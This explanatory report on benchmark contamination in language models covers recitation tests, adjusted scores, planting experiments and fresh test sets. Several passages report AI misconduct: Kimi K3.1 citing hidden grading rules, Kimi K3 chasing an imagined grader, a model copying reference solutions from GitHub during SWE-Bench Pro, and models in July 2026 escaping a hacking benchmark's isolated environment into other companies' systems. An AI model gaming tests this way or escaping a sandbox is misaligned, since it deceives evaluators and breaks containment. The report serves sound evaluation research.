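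WinoGrande is a false alarm because its items come in pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. For instance, one sentence says that a surgeon gets the easier cases, and the other says the harder ones. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it, which explains why all four models have nearly the same rate.

The strict rule can also miss leaks, so a rate of zero means only that this probe found no match. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduces the text of 98.8% of these problems, but only 6.1% count as leaked under the rule because the code seldom matches the newer solution. The rates are also not strictly comparable between benchmarks, because the runs on MMLU stopped after 256 tokens, enough for only a few more questions, while those on GPQA had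 4,096.

### A score without the recited items

To see how much of each score could depend on leaked items, the researchers marked every recited item wrong and kept the total number of items the same:

adjusted score = original score − share of items both recited and answered correctly.

The averages over the 20 benchmarks changed as follows:

| Base model | Original | Adjusted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
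| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. The adjusted order does not depend on the strict rule. If reciting the question alone is enough to lose credit, ERNIE's average falls to 60.93 and the other three models keep their places.

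The adjusted score is a pessimistic lower bound, because it assumes that the model would have failed every recited item without having seen it. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100 to 3.7. ERNIE recites 158 of the 164 problems, so 3.7 is the highest adjusted score it could have received, however well it can program.

The published figures also show how ERNIE did on the items it did not recite. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense, it got 71 of those 73 items right, or 97%, so its original score of 98.6 is surely closer to its ability than its adjusted score of 14.2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, ERNIE answered 76% of the recited items correctly but only 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47.5 and 50.9 on the whole test, so ERNIE's original lead of about 8 points may come entirely from the items it can recite.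 This comparison is only a rough guide, because the recited items may also be easier and ERNIE may have seen some of the others too.

In another respect the adjustment is too lenient, because it gives full credit for items that a model has seen but doesn't recite in full. ERNIE keeps 78.7 of its 84.8 points on HumanEval+, although it can write out almost every problem. The adjusted score is therefore a lower bound only for the detected items. The adjustment also penalises false alarms on WinoGrande, which account for about a third of the small losses of DeepSeek and Hy3. The evidence shows that ERNIE's 5-point lead over MiMo is no reason to prefer it, but doesn't establish that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

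### Rules found only in hidden tests

Agents rarely recite whole test items, but what they write while working can also reveal that they have seen the test. A recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, according to Moonshot, the extra training included much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good mark.

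*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research on K3.1's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. In 23.3% of attempts, K3.1's output presented a grading rule that exists only in the hidden tests as one of the model's instructions, while K3's output never did this. When a changed task file contradicted such a rule, K3.1 still applied the original rule.

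The benchleaking researchers repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. A language model judged whether each attempt contained a hidden rule that was in neither the instructions nor the agent's tool output.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions on request | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

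One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale, without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers had K3.1 list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While working normally on another task, the model considered an extra correction to a measurement but rejected it, citing an instruction that did not exist. It had a doubt about the physics, but the hidden test accepted its value.

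Some of these cases could be good guesses. The usual ranges of a choir's voices are textbook knowledge, and a model asked to list instructions may invent some. Guessing is less likely to explain the whole pattern, because K3, the older model, has the same general knowledge but produced far fewer hidden rules. If the two models were equally prone to producing them, a difference as large as 9 tasks against 1 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. K3's six cases in the second setting suggest how many might come from guesses or mistakes by the judge, unless K3 also had some exposure.

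K3.1 started from K3, so it probably learned the rules in its later training. It may have read the tests, but if its reinforcement learning included these tasks or close copies, it could also have learned the rules from repeated passes and failures. Either way, the rules would not help on fresh tasks.

An agent can talk about its grader without having seen the test. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3, working on biology tasks, constantly referred to a "grader", even when there was none, and spent much of its effort guessing what the task's writer wanted. This looks like benchmaxxing. It is evidence of contamination when an agent states the specific rule that a hidden test enforces.

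### What the benchmark's maker can do

A benchmark's maker can make exposure easier to detect by putting the same long, random string of characters in every file. Developers can search for this marker and remove the files that contain it before training. If they don't, an outsider can later give the model the first few characters and test whether it completes the string. The string is too long and random to guess, so a correct completion proves that the model trained on some document containing it, though that document may have been a web page that only discussed the benchmark. The method also misses copies without the string, such as a question quoted in a blog. As Braun points out, the marker has to be added before publication, so it can't help with benchmarks already in use.

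A watermark puts the marker into the wording of the benchmark. The maker has a language model rewrite the items with a slight preference for certain words, which a secret key determines, and later checks whether a suspect model has picked up the same preference. This can work even when a copy no longer carries any marker string. But it needs many items to be reliable, and the rewriting must not change the meaning of the questions.

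### Five kinds of contamination

Makers can also keep their items private, but that prevents only one of the five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. They group the kinds by which remedies fail against them:

| Kind | How the answer reaches the model | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training data contains the item, exact or reworded | Keep items private, or remove them from training data |
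| Derivative | Training data contains the document behind the item | Write items that combine several sources |
| Temporal | Training data reveals an outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training data ends |
| Distributional | Training data contains many items built on the same pattern | Alter the items or generate new ones |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | Isolate the test and read the logs |

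A private medical benchmark, for example, may consist of new questions about published case reports. The questions are not in the model's training data, but the reports may be. Soft contamination covers two of these kinds, since rewordings count as direct contamination and close equivalents count as distributional contamination.

Acquired contamination leaves no trace in the training data, so none of the searches described here would have caught the model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro. It can also occur in one test run and not another, so a benchmark's maker cannot rule it out in advance for everyone who uses the benchmark. Cutting off the internet usually helps, but in July 2026 models broke out of a hacking benchmark's isolated environment and into other companies' systems. Accounts differ on whether this breach gave them access to the answers.

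Outsiders can check little of this themselves, so they depend largely on what developers report. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 38 documents, a mix of developers' reports on their own models, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 21% mentioned direct contamination at all, and 5% fully described how it was handled. Of the 21 documents where the model could have looked up answers during the test, one fully explained how the evaluators had prevented or checked for this. No document covered all five kinds, and developers' reports disclosed the least.

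These percentages are rough. The two readers often disagreed, with a median agreement of 0.21 across the questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also assessed only the first capability score in each document, which may not have been the best documented. But even if every passing mention counted as a full account, about four documents in five would still have no account of direct contamination.

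Angulo and colleagues propose publishing each score with a short form that marks each kind as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. A developer who writes "unknown" should add whether nobody could check, nobody did, or the company is withholding the answer. An evaluator can ask any developer the same questions. If the developer replies that the company is withholding the answer, that is worth pursuing, because it means the answer exists.

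## Estimating how many points exposure is worth

A model that has seen a test may owe many points to it or almost none, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash's results on GPQA and OpenBookQA suggest. To tell which, an evaluator needs the difference

inflation = the exposed model's score − the score it would have had without exposure,

and nobody can observe the second score for a finished model. The adjusted scores in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* only put an upper limit on the inflation from recited items.

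Researchers can estimate how much exposure inflates scores by planting test items in training data. Some train pairs of models whose training data differs only in the planted items. Others plant a random part of a benchmark and compare one model's scores on the planted and unplanted items, which should be equally hard on average. Both methods take a lot of computing power, so researchers mostly use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

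### Planting copies of a maths test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed compute budget.

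With up to ten copies, models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling. The models' loss on the reference solutions reacted much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is training compute and E is the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. On clean data E was 3.59, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of about 3%. Almost every model trained with even one copy had a lower loss than that. Taken literally, one copy of the test was worth more than infinite compute, though this relies on extrapolating from very small models. A single copy can therefore leave a clear trace in the loss while adding almost nothing to the score.

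When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none. They had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. This is weaker evidence about larger models, because models this small solve almost no MATH problems without leaked solutions, so they had little existing ability to build on.

Random sampling also disrupted the memorised solutions. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with up to ten copies, but it cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long solutions, since one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time reproduces a 100-token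 solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A steep fall in accuracy at higher temperatures may therefore be a sign of memorisation, but this experiment tested only models that had no other way to solve the problems.

### Why the inflation can fade

A hundred copies is a large share of the training data for models this small. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size Meta used for Llama 3, one copy would be about a ten-millionth of the data.

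Schaeffer and colleagues also trained some models on up to 16 times as much fresh text, which improved the models in general but diluted the copies. For the 34-million-parameter model, the extra text lowered the loss on the test items when there were fewer than about 32 copies and raised it when there were more. For a 93-million-parameter model, the turning point was a single copy. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a narrower dataset, had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered test loss for models with fewer than ten copies and raised it for those with more. The fine-tuned models usually also improved on altered problems, so they were learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions.

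Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, had gone further and found that inflation can vanish altogether. They planted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, repeating some 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, later repeated the experiment with much more training data. The last row comes from the repeat:

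| Parameters | Training tokens | Inflation, 4 copies | Inflation, 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 points | 54.2 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 points | 43.3 points |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | about 1 point | about 19 points |

The model in the last row differs from the one above it mainly in having more than six times the training data.

 

Four copies were enough to raise multiple-choice scores, but ten copies of MATH barely helped. The scoring method probably explains much of this difference. In these multiple-choice tests, a model only has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, while in MATH it has to write out a whole solution.

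Bordt and colleagues planted benchmark items during one stretch of a small model's training, then continued with fresh text. After 100 more tokens per parameter, even the items with 144 copies had no measurable advantage. When they instead kept reusing the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stalled. They also trained OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on four copies of four benchmarks. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but it lost 87% of that rise during the next 13% of its remaining training.

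Part of the mechanism is weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. What is left of an update after many steps is

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₃λ)…,

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ the strength of the decay. With γ at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this formula implies in every case Bordt and colleagues tested. From the formula they estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, although they couldn't test this directly.

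Timing therefore matters as much as the number of copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, planting each test item between 0 and 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. But the finished model had not memorised items planted only in the first quarter of training, and it remembered items planted only in the last quarter better than items spread throughout. The estimates for small numbers of copies are uncertain, because a reanalysis in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found that differences in item difficulty could produce an effect about as large as that of four copies.

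Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, offer an explanation for why some leaks have large effects and others negligible ones. In their account, how much a model memorises a test depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising would reduce its total training loss). The relevant measure of exposure is the test's share of the training data. More data shrinks that share, which fits the fading that Bordt and colleagues observed, while more parameters increase the effect of a given share. Leading models have far more data and parameters than any model in these experiments, so the experiments can't settle how many points a given leak adds to leading models' scores. They suggest, however, that a few stray web pages early in a long training run matter much less than test files added near the end.

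### Leaks that resurface

Contamination whose effect seems to have faded may still affect a model's scores after post-training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued training four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of simple Python problems) placed near the start. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups on the benchmarks' legitimate training problems, after which the groups' scores differed by 2 to 4 points in nearly every comparison.

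On GSM8K, which has about 1,300 test items, gaps this small are only one or two standard errors for any single model, but most models moved in the same direction. Contaminated models that were later fine-tuned on worked solutions were ahead only on the leaked tests, while those later trained with reinforcement learning were also slightly ahead on similar tests that had not leaked, so some of their advantage was real skill. An earlier checkpoint may look clean, so evaluators have to test the released model itself to measure its inflation.

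Training a new model on a contaminated model's outputs, by contrast, mostly removes the leaked advantage, according to *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*.

### Close equivalents of test items

All of these experiments planted exact copies, but training data also contains many problems that are equivalent to test items but worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in Olmo 3's published training data. They counted a training example as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For instance, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different function that does the same job. Programmers often write such functions, so it could have got there without anyone copying the benchmark.

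Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its earlier data. For each test item, they retrieved the 100 closest texts in each dataset and used language models to judge whether each was equivalent to the item. They found at least one equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

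The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some equivalents. False matches, however, inflate the figures. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs, and at that rate, 100 unrelated texts would almost certainly produce at least one false match. A second model rechecked the matches to reduce this problem. The MBPP result is the more reliable of the two because about 40% of its closest candidates were equivalents.

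They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of the items in half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories, and ZebraLogic consists of logic grid puzzles. Where they tried several kinds of equivalent, the table shows the kind that most raised the score on the half used for training. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Equivalents: trained half | Equivalents: other half |
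|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 22 points on both halves, including the problems for which the model had trained on no copies or equivalents. Training on texts that only resembled MuSR problems hardly helped. But the worked answers came from Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. ZebraLogic shows no such gain for equivalents, and Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test. The 7-point gain on the other half of MBPP is suggestive, at about 1.5 standard errors.

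Gains seldom carried over to related benchmarks. Accuracy on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, stayed at about 28% after training on MuSR equivalents, but guessing would score about 24% there, so the test could easily have missed an improvement. Training on MBPP equivalents, however, raised accuracy on HumanEval from 55% to 67%.

To estimate the effect in realistic conditions, the researchers mixed equivalents into ordinary fine-tuning data at the rate they had found for MBPP, about 4 per 10,000 examples for each test item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than models trained without the equivalents. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without equivalents got worse. The rate may also be too high, since Olmo 3's data contained no natural equivalents of MuSR problems.

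Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". Hubble gives another reason for caution, because the model still failed the original MMLU questions after Wei and colleagues planted paraphrases of them early on, during general training. Equivalent questions may matter most in later training, when worked solutions are more concentrated in the data.

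### Why a private set may not help

Comparing a model's scores on public and private items detects memorisation of particular items, but it can't detect practice on the template that both sets share. Benchmark owners often treat similar scores on the two sets as evidence that a model hasn't overfitted. On MuSR, that check would have revealed no problem. After training on equivalents of one half, the model scored 87.5% on that half and 87.9% on the other, both about 22 points higher than before.

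A gain from practising the template may also hold in full on a fresh replication set. That gain is real for tasks built on the template, so whether it counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Paraphrasing the items can also miss contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) estimates inflation by subtracting a model's score on paraphrased items from its score on the originals. It found an average effect of 0.19 in models trained on the original test items and almost none in models trained only on legitimate data. For models trained on the paraphrases, the estimate was −0.09, which wrongly suggested that they were clean.

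### Giving every model the same preparation

Since nobody can remove all this practice from the training data, another option is to equalise it across models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. "Training on the test task" is the paper's term for using knowledge of a benchmark's task, though not necessarily any test items, during training, for example by including question-and-answer data or choosing the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores.

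They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices openly. To separate the effect of newness from that of scale, they fitted

score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. They then gave every model the same fine-tuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and fitted the equation again.

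| Test | Newer models' lead before | Lead after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

Neither remaining lead was statistically significant. Models with more compute still scored higher after the fine-tuning, so it had not made all the models equal. Older models improved much more than newer ones, as expected if the newer ones had already received similar training.

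Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, fine-tuned copies of older models beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, but further fine-tuning of both groups erased these leads. The second changed the question format. On ARC-Challenge, newer models had no lead when the test compared the likelihood of each answer, but led by 12 points when it listed the options by letter, as MMLU does. Their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared when it was switched to the first format. Memorisation can't easily explain a lead that depends on the format, so the newer models were probably better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

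These results concern progress at equal compute, so newer models may still have been better overall. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar training compute, and it needs much less compute to run. The models are also old by current standards, and the adjustment requires fine-tuning every model, which companies often don't allow.

One objection is that preparing for a task gives a model real skill, which benefits users whether or not a benchmark inspired the preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept that such training is legitimate. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and other athletes adopted it. Similarly, the researchers would let every model prepare before the comparison. They add that people usually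 adapt base models before using them, so a lead that disappears with a little fine-tuning is a poor reason to choose one.

That reply is strongest for a developer choosing a model to build on. A buyer who will use a finished model as is benefits from its preparation, and can reasonably count the unadjusted gain if the work resembles the test. The adjustment matters a great deal for someone forecasting progress, because after equal preparation, newer models' advantage over older ones at the same compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

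## Comparing scores on newly written or newly collected problems

Anyone with ordinary access can test models on questions the models haven't seen, whereas few outsiders can fine-tune every model before comparing them. An evaluator can write new questions in the style of the old ones, take them from contests held after the models came out, or divide an existing benchmark by the date of each item. The new questions have to be about as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. In the ImageNet replication, the new photographs were harder than the originals despite careful matching.

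### Building a fair fresh set

Ideally, a fresh set differs from the original only in being new. These steps bring it closer to that:

1. Repeat the original collection steps, with the same kinds of sources, writers, instructions and filters. Keep the models under comparison away from the new items until the set is complete.
2. Match the difficulty on anything measurable, such as the topic, the number of steps in a solution or the size of the answer.
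3. Have people who took no part in the writing attempt both sets. They should find them equally hard and be unable to tell new items from old.
4. Run both sets on models whose training data ends before the original came out. They can't have seen either set, so they should score the same on both.
5. Fix the harness. Every model needs the same prompts, tools and limits on both sets, so rerun the original set instead of relying on published scores.
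6. Decide how many items the set needs before looking at any results.

The number of items depends on how large a loss the evaluator wants to detect. Let d be the share of items on which the two models get different results, m the number of original items, and L the loss in the gain, written as a fraction. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, its standard error can be at most L/2.8. This requires about

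n = d / ((L/2.8)² − d/m)

fresh items. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of items and the original set has 1,300. About 180 fresh items are then enough to reveal that a 10-point gain has vanished, but it takes about 1,200 to reveal that it has halved. If the original set has only 500 items, no fresh set is large enough to detect the halving reliably, because the original gain is itself too noisy.

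### GSM1k, a copy of a school arithmetic test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI followed most of these steps to build GSM1k, a new test modeled on GSM8K, which was then a standard test of mathematical reasoning. People wrote the problems without any help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve, so that the mix of short and long problems matched GSM8K's.

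The writers produced 2,108 problems. After a first review, a second person solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. This left 1,419 problems, or 1,375 after a final audit. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, and large numbers are harder for language models, so the team dropped more problems until the spread of answers matched GSM8K's, leaving 1,205 in the finished set.

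Three checks suggested that the two sets were about equally hard. In the first, 19 people saw groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. In the third, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, both trained only on data from before 2021, scored about the same on both sets. This last check is the weakest because models that old can solve few such problems, so their scores could be similar even if one set were harder.

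Zhang and colleagues then ran the current models on both sets with the same prompt format and settings. They raised the default answer limit from 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models ran out of space before they finished reasoning. The largest score drops were about 8 points. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error of the drop is about 1.6 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 8, but it could explain a drop of 2 or 3 in a single model.

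Patterns across model families are more convincing. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard also did much worse. If a model from one of these families led a GPT or Claude model by 5 points on GSM8K but dropped 8 points more on the new problems, it would trail by 3 points on them.

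The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems, which fits the hint from the timed test that these were a little easier. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Zhang and colleagues consider whether strong models can solve the problems without recalling them, or whether their developers are more careful about training data. They lean toward the first explanation, since Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only its largest model.

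Limited room for improvement probably contributed as well, since a model that could solve 95% of GSM8K without recall can gain at most 5 points from recalling the rest. The result is therefore less reassuring about a hard benchmark, where even a leading model could gain many points from recall.

Overfitted models were still capable, and most of Phi-2's apparent skill for its size was real. It lost 6 points on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

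### Does familiarity with the text predict the drop?

Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to GSM8K's test items, averaging over characters instead of tokens so that models that split text differently could be compared. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was weak (0.36, p = 0.03), accounting for only about 13% of the variation in the ranks. The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would mean a stronger relationship, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself.

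Several models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the items the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned them the highest, yet the two had similar drops. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the items a fairly low probability. It was trained with a second model that marks each step of a solution, which may have exposed it to GSM8K's reasoning but not to the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the items high probabilities but hardly dropped at all. Their published training data contains a few GSM8K examples, which apparently did not raise their scores.

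An unusually high probability is thus a reason to try fresh items, but it gives no estimate of how many points to subtract. GSM1k could serve as a fresh set only for a limited time, because the team committed to publishing it by June 2025 at the latest, and later models can train on public data.

### Testing whether the copy is good enough

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, proposed a formal standard for such copies. They call a copy that meets it a retro-holdout: a set written after the fact that could pass for a part of the benchmark its makers had held back. They built one for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, and again used no language models to write the questions. The copy had to pass four statistical tests:

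| Test | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Three models from before TruthfulQA answer both sets | Scores differ by 1.2 to 3.3 points | No difference |
| A small language model, trained for the task, sorts questions into old and new | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the one new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Software compares how similar in meaning the questions in each set are | No significant difference | No significant difference |

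The writers revised the new question set repeatedly. Tools highlighted words that made the new questions recognizable and topics that one set covered more than the other, so the writers could correct them.

Across 20 models, scores were up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh copy. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. These drops are large, but GPT-4's was 2 points smaller than GPT-3.5's, so its lead over GPT-3.5 was 2 points larger on the fresh questions.

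An earlier experiment tested whether the same three models could fill in a hidden wrong answer from TruthfulQA word for word. Mistral 7B did so most often, in 15% of cases, but its score was the least inflated. Three models are too few to establish a pattern.

Haimes and colleagues conclude that any significant gap must come from some form of gaming, but passing the four tests doesn't rule out an undetected difference. The comparison on older models has margins of up to 8 points, nearly as large as Mistral's score inflation. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from a difference in difficulty that the older models were too weak to reveal.

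The copy also covers only the non-adversarial questions in the benchmark's misconceptions category. TruthfulQA filtered its adversarial questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. Nobody can repeat that step because that version is no longer available. The same problem affects any benchmark that keeps only the questions current models fail.

### New competition papers

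School and university contests provide new problems every year, and their organisers check the problems for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on these problems within hours or days of each contest. One of its main sources is the AIME, an American high-school exam with 30 problems a year. Each answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it.

Researchers compared models' scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year, with their scores on AIME 2025. To adjust for difficulty, they used the results of the students who sat each exam. If the best tenth of students scored lower one year, a model of similar ability should score lower too. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than the students' results would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40 points better. The excess was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics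 Tournament (HMMT), which is less well known and probably less common in training data.

The student results are a sensible but imperfect control, because a problem that is hard for students may be easy for a model. Thirty problems is also a very small sample. If two models disagree on 20% of problems and attempt each one once, comparing two such exams can reliably detect a drop in the gain only if it is at least about 32 points. Testing more models doesn't remove this noise, since they all attempt the same problems.

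MathArena's published margins are narrower than this suggests because it counts four attempts at a problem as four independent results. It reports DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2025 as 70%, with a margin of 8.2 points. If the model's four attempts at each problem always had the same result, the correct margin would be 16.4 points. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that repeated attempts do not create new test items, and calculates uncertainty across problems rather than attempts.

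Later evidence supports contamination as the explanation for the high AIME 2024 scores. *VeRA* (2026) compared the average scores of 16 models on contest problems and on fresh variants of the same problems, which reduced the effect of differences between each year's problems. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the variants, scores fell by 12.8 points on AIME 2024 and 6.9 on AIME 2025. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, scores fell by 15.1 and 6.3 points. On Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard but less widely used, scores fell by only about 1 point. If the variants were just harder than the originals, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen by more.

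The fall on AIME 2025 is also a reminder that a new exam does not stay fresh. The problem is worse for older exams. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) removed problems that overlapped with its training and validation data from a collection of AIME problems. This left only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

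A newly written exam may still include problems similar to existing ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 AIME 2025 problems already online, compared with one for HMMT. Most of these were easier problems, which strong models would probably have solved anyway.

### Gains on the contests of 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent gains in mathematics have held up on new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's May report, includes results from the December 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, in a harness built for writing proofs, scored 86%, enough to place among the top three students. The official jury marked its work, and the team used only models available at the time, so none could have trained on the problems.

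On the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 problems. It came out in April 2026, the month after the contest, so training on those problems is unlikely, though possible. No ordinary change in difficulty could explain a gain of more than 90 points.

Smaller gains are harder to confirm, because the leading models already solve nearly all contest problems. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. MathArena has therefore added harder material, including ArXivMath, a set of 103 questions drawn from research papers posted between January and April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 67.0%. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of this 7-point gain would be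 about 6 points, so these scores alone don't establish that GPT-5.5 is better at such questions.

A harder set can exaggerate progress if its makers used models to select the problems. MathArena's Apex consists of 12 contest problems from 2025 that no model solved in the team's tests that August. The best score is now 80%. Some of the earlier models may have failed a problem by bad luck, so a fair comparison requires running them again instead of assuming that they score zero.

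### Comparing problems by date

If a benchmark records when each problem was published, an evaluator can build a fresh set from it without writing new problems. LiveCodeBench collects problems from three programming contest sites and labels each with its release date. *SOD* (2026) describes a version with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The evaluator compares a model's score on problems released before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with its score on later ones. A lower score on the later problems suggests that some of the earlier score came from exposure to those problems during training.

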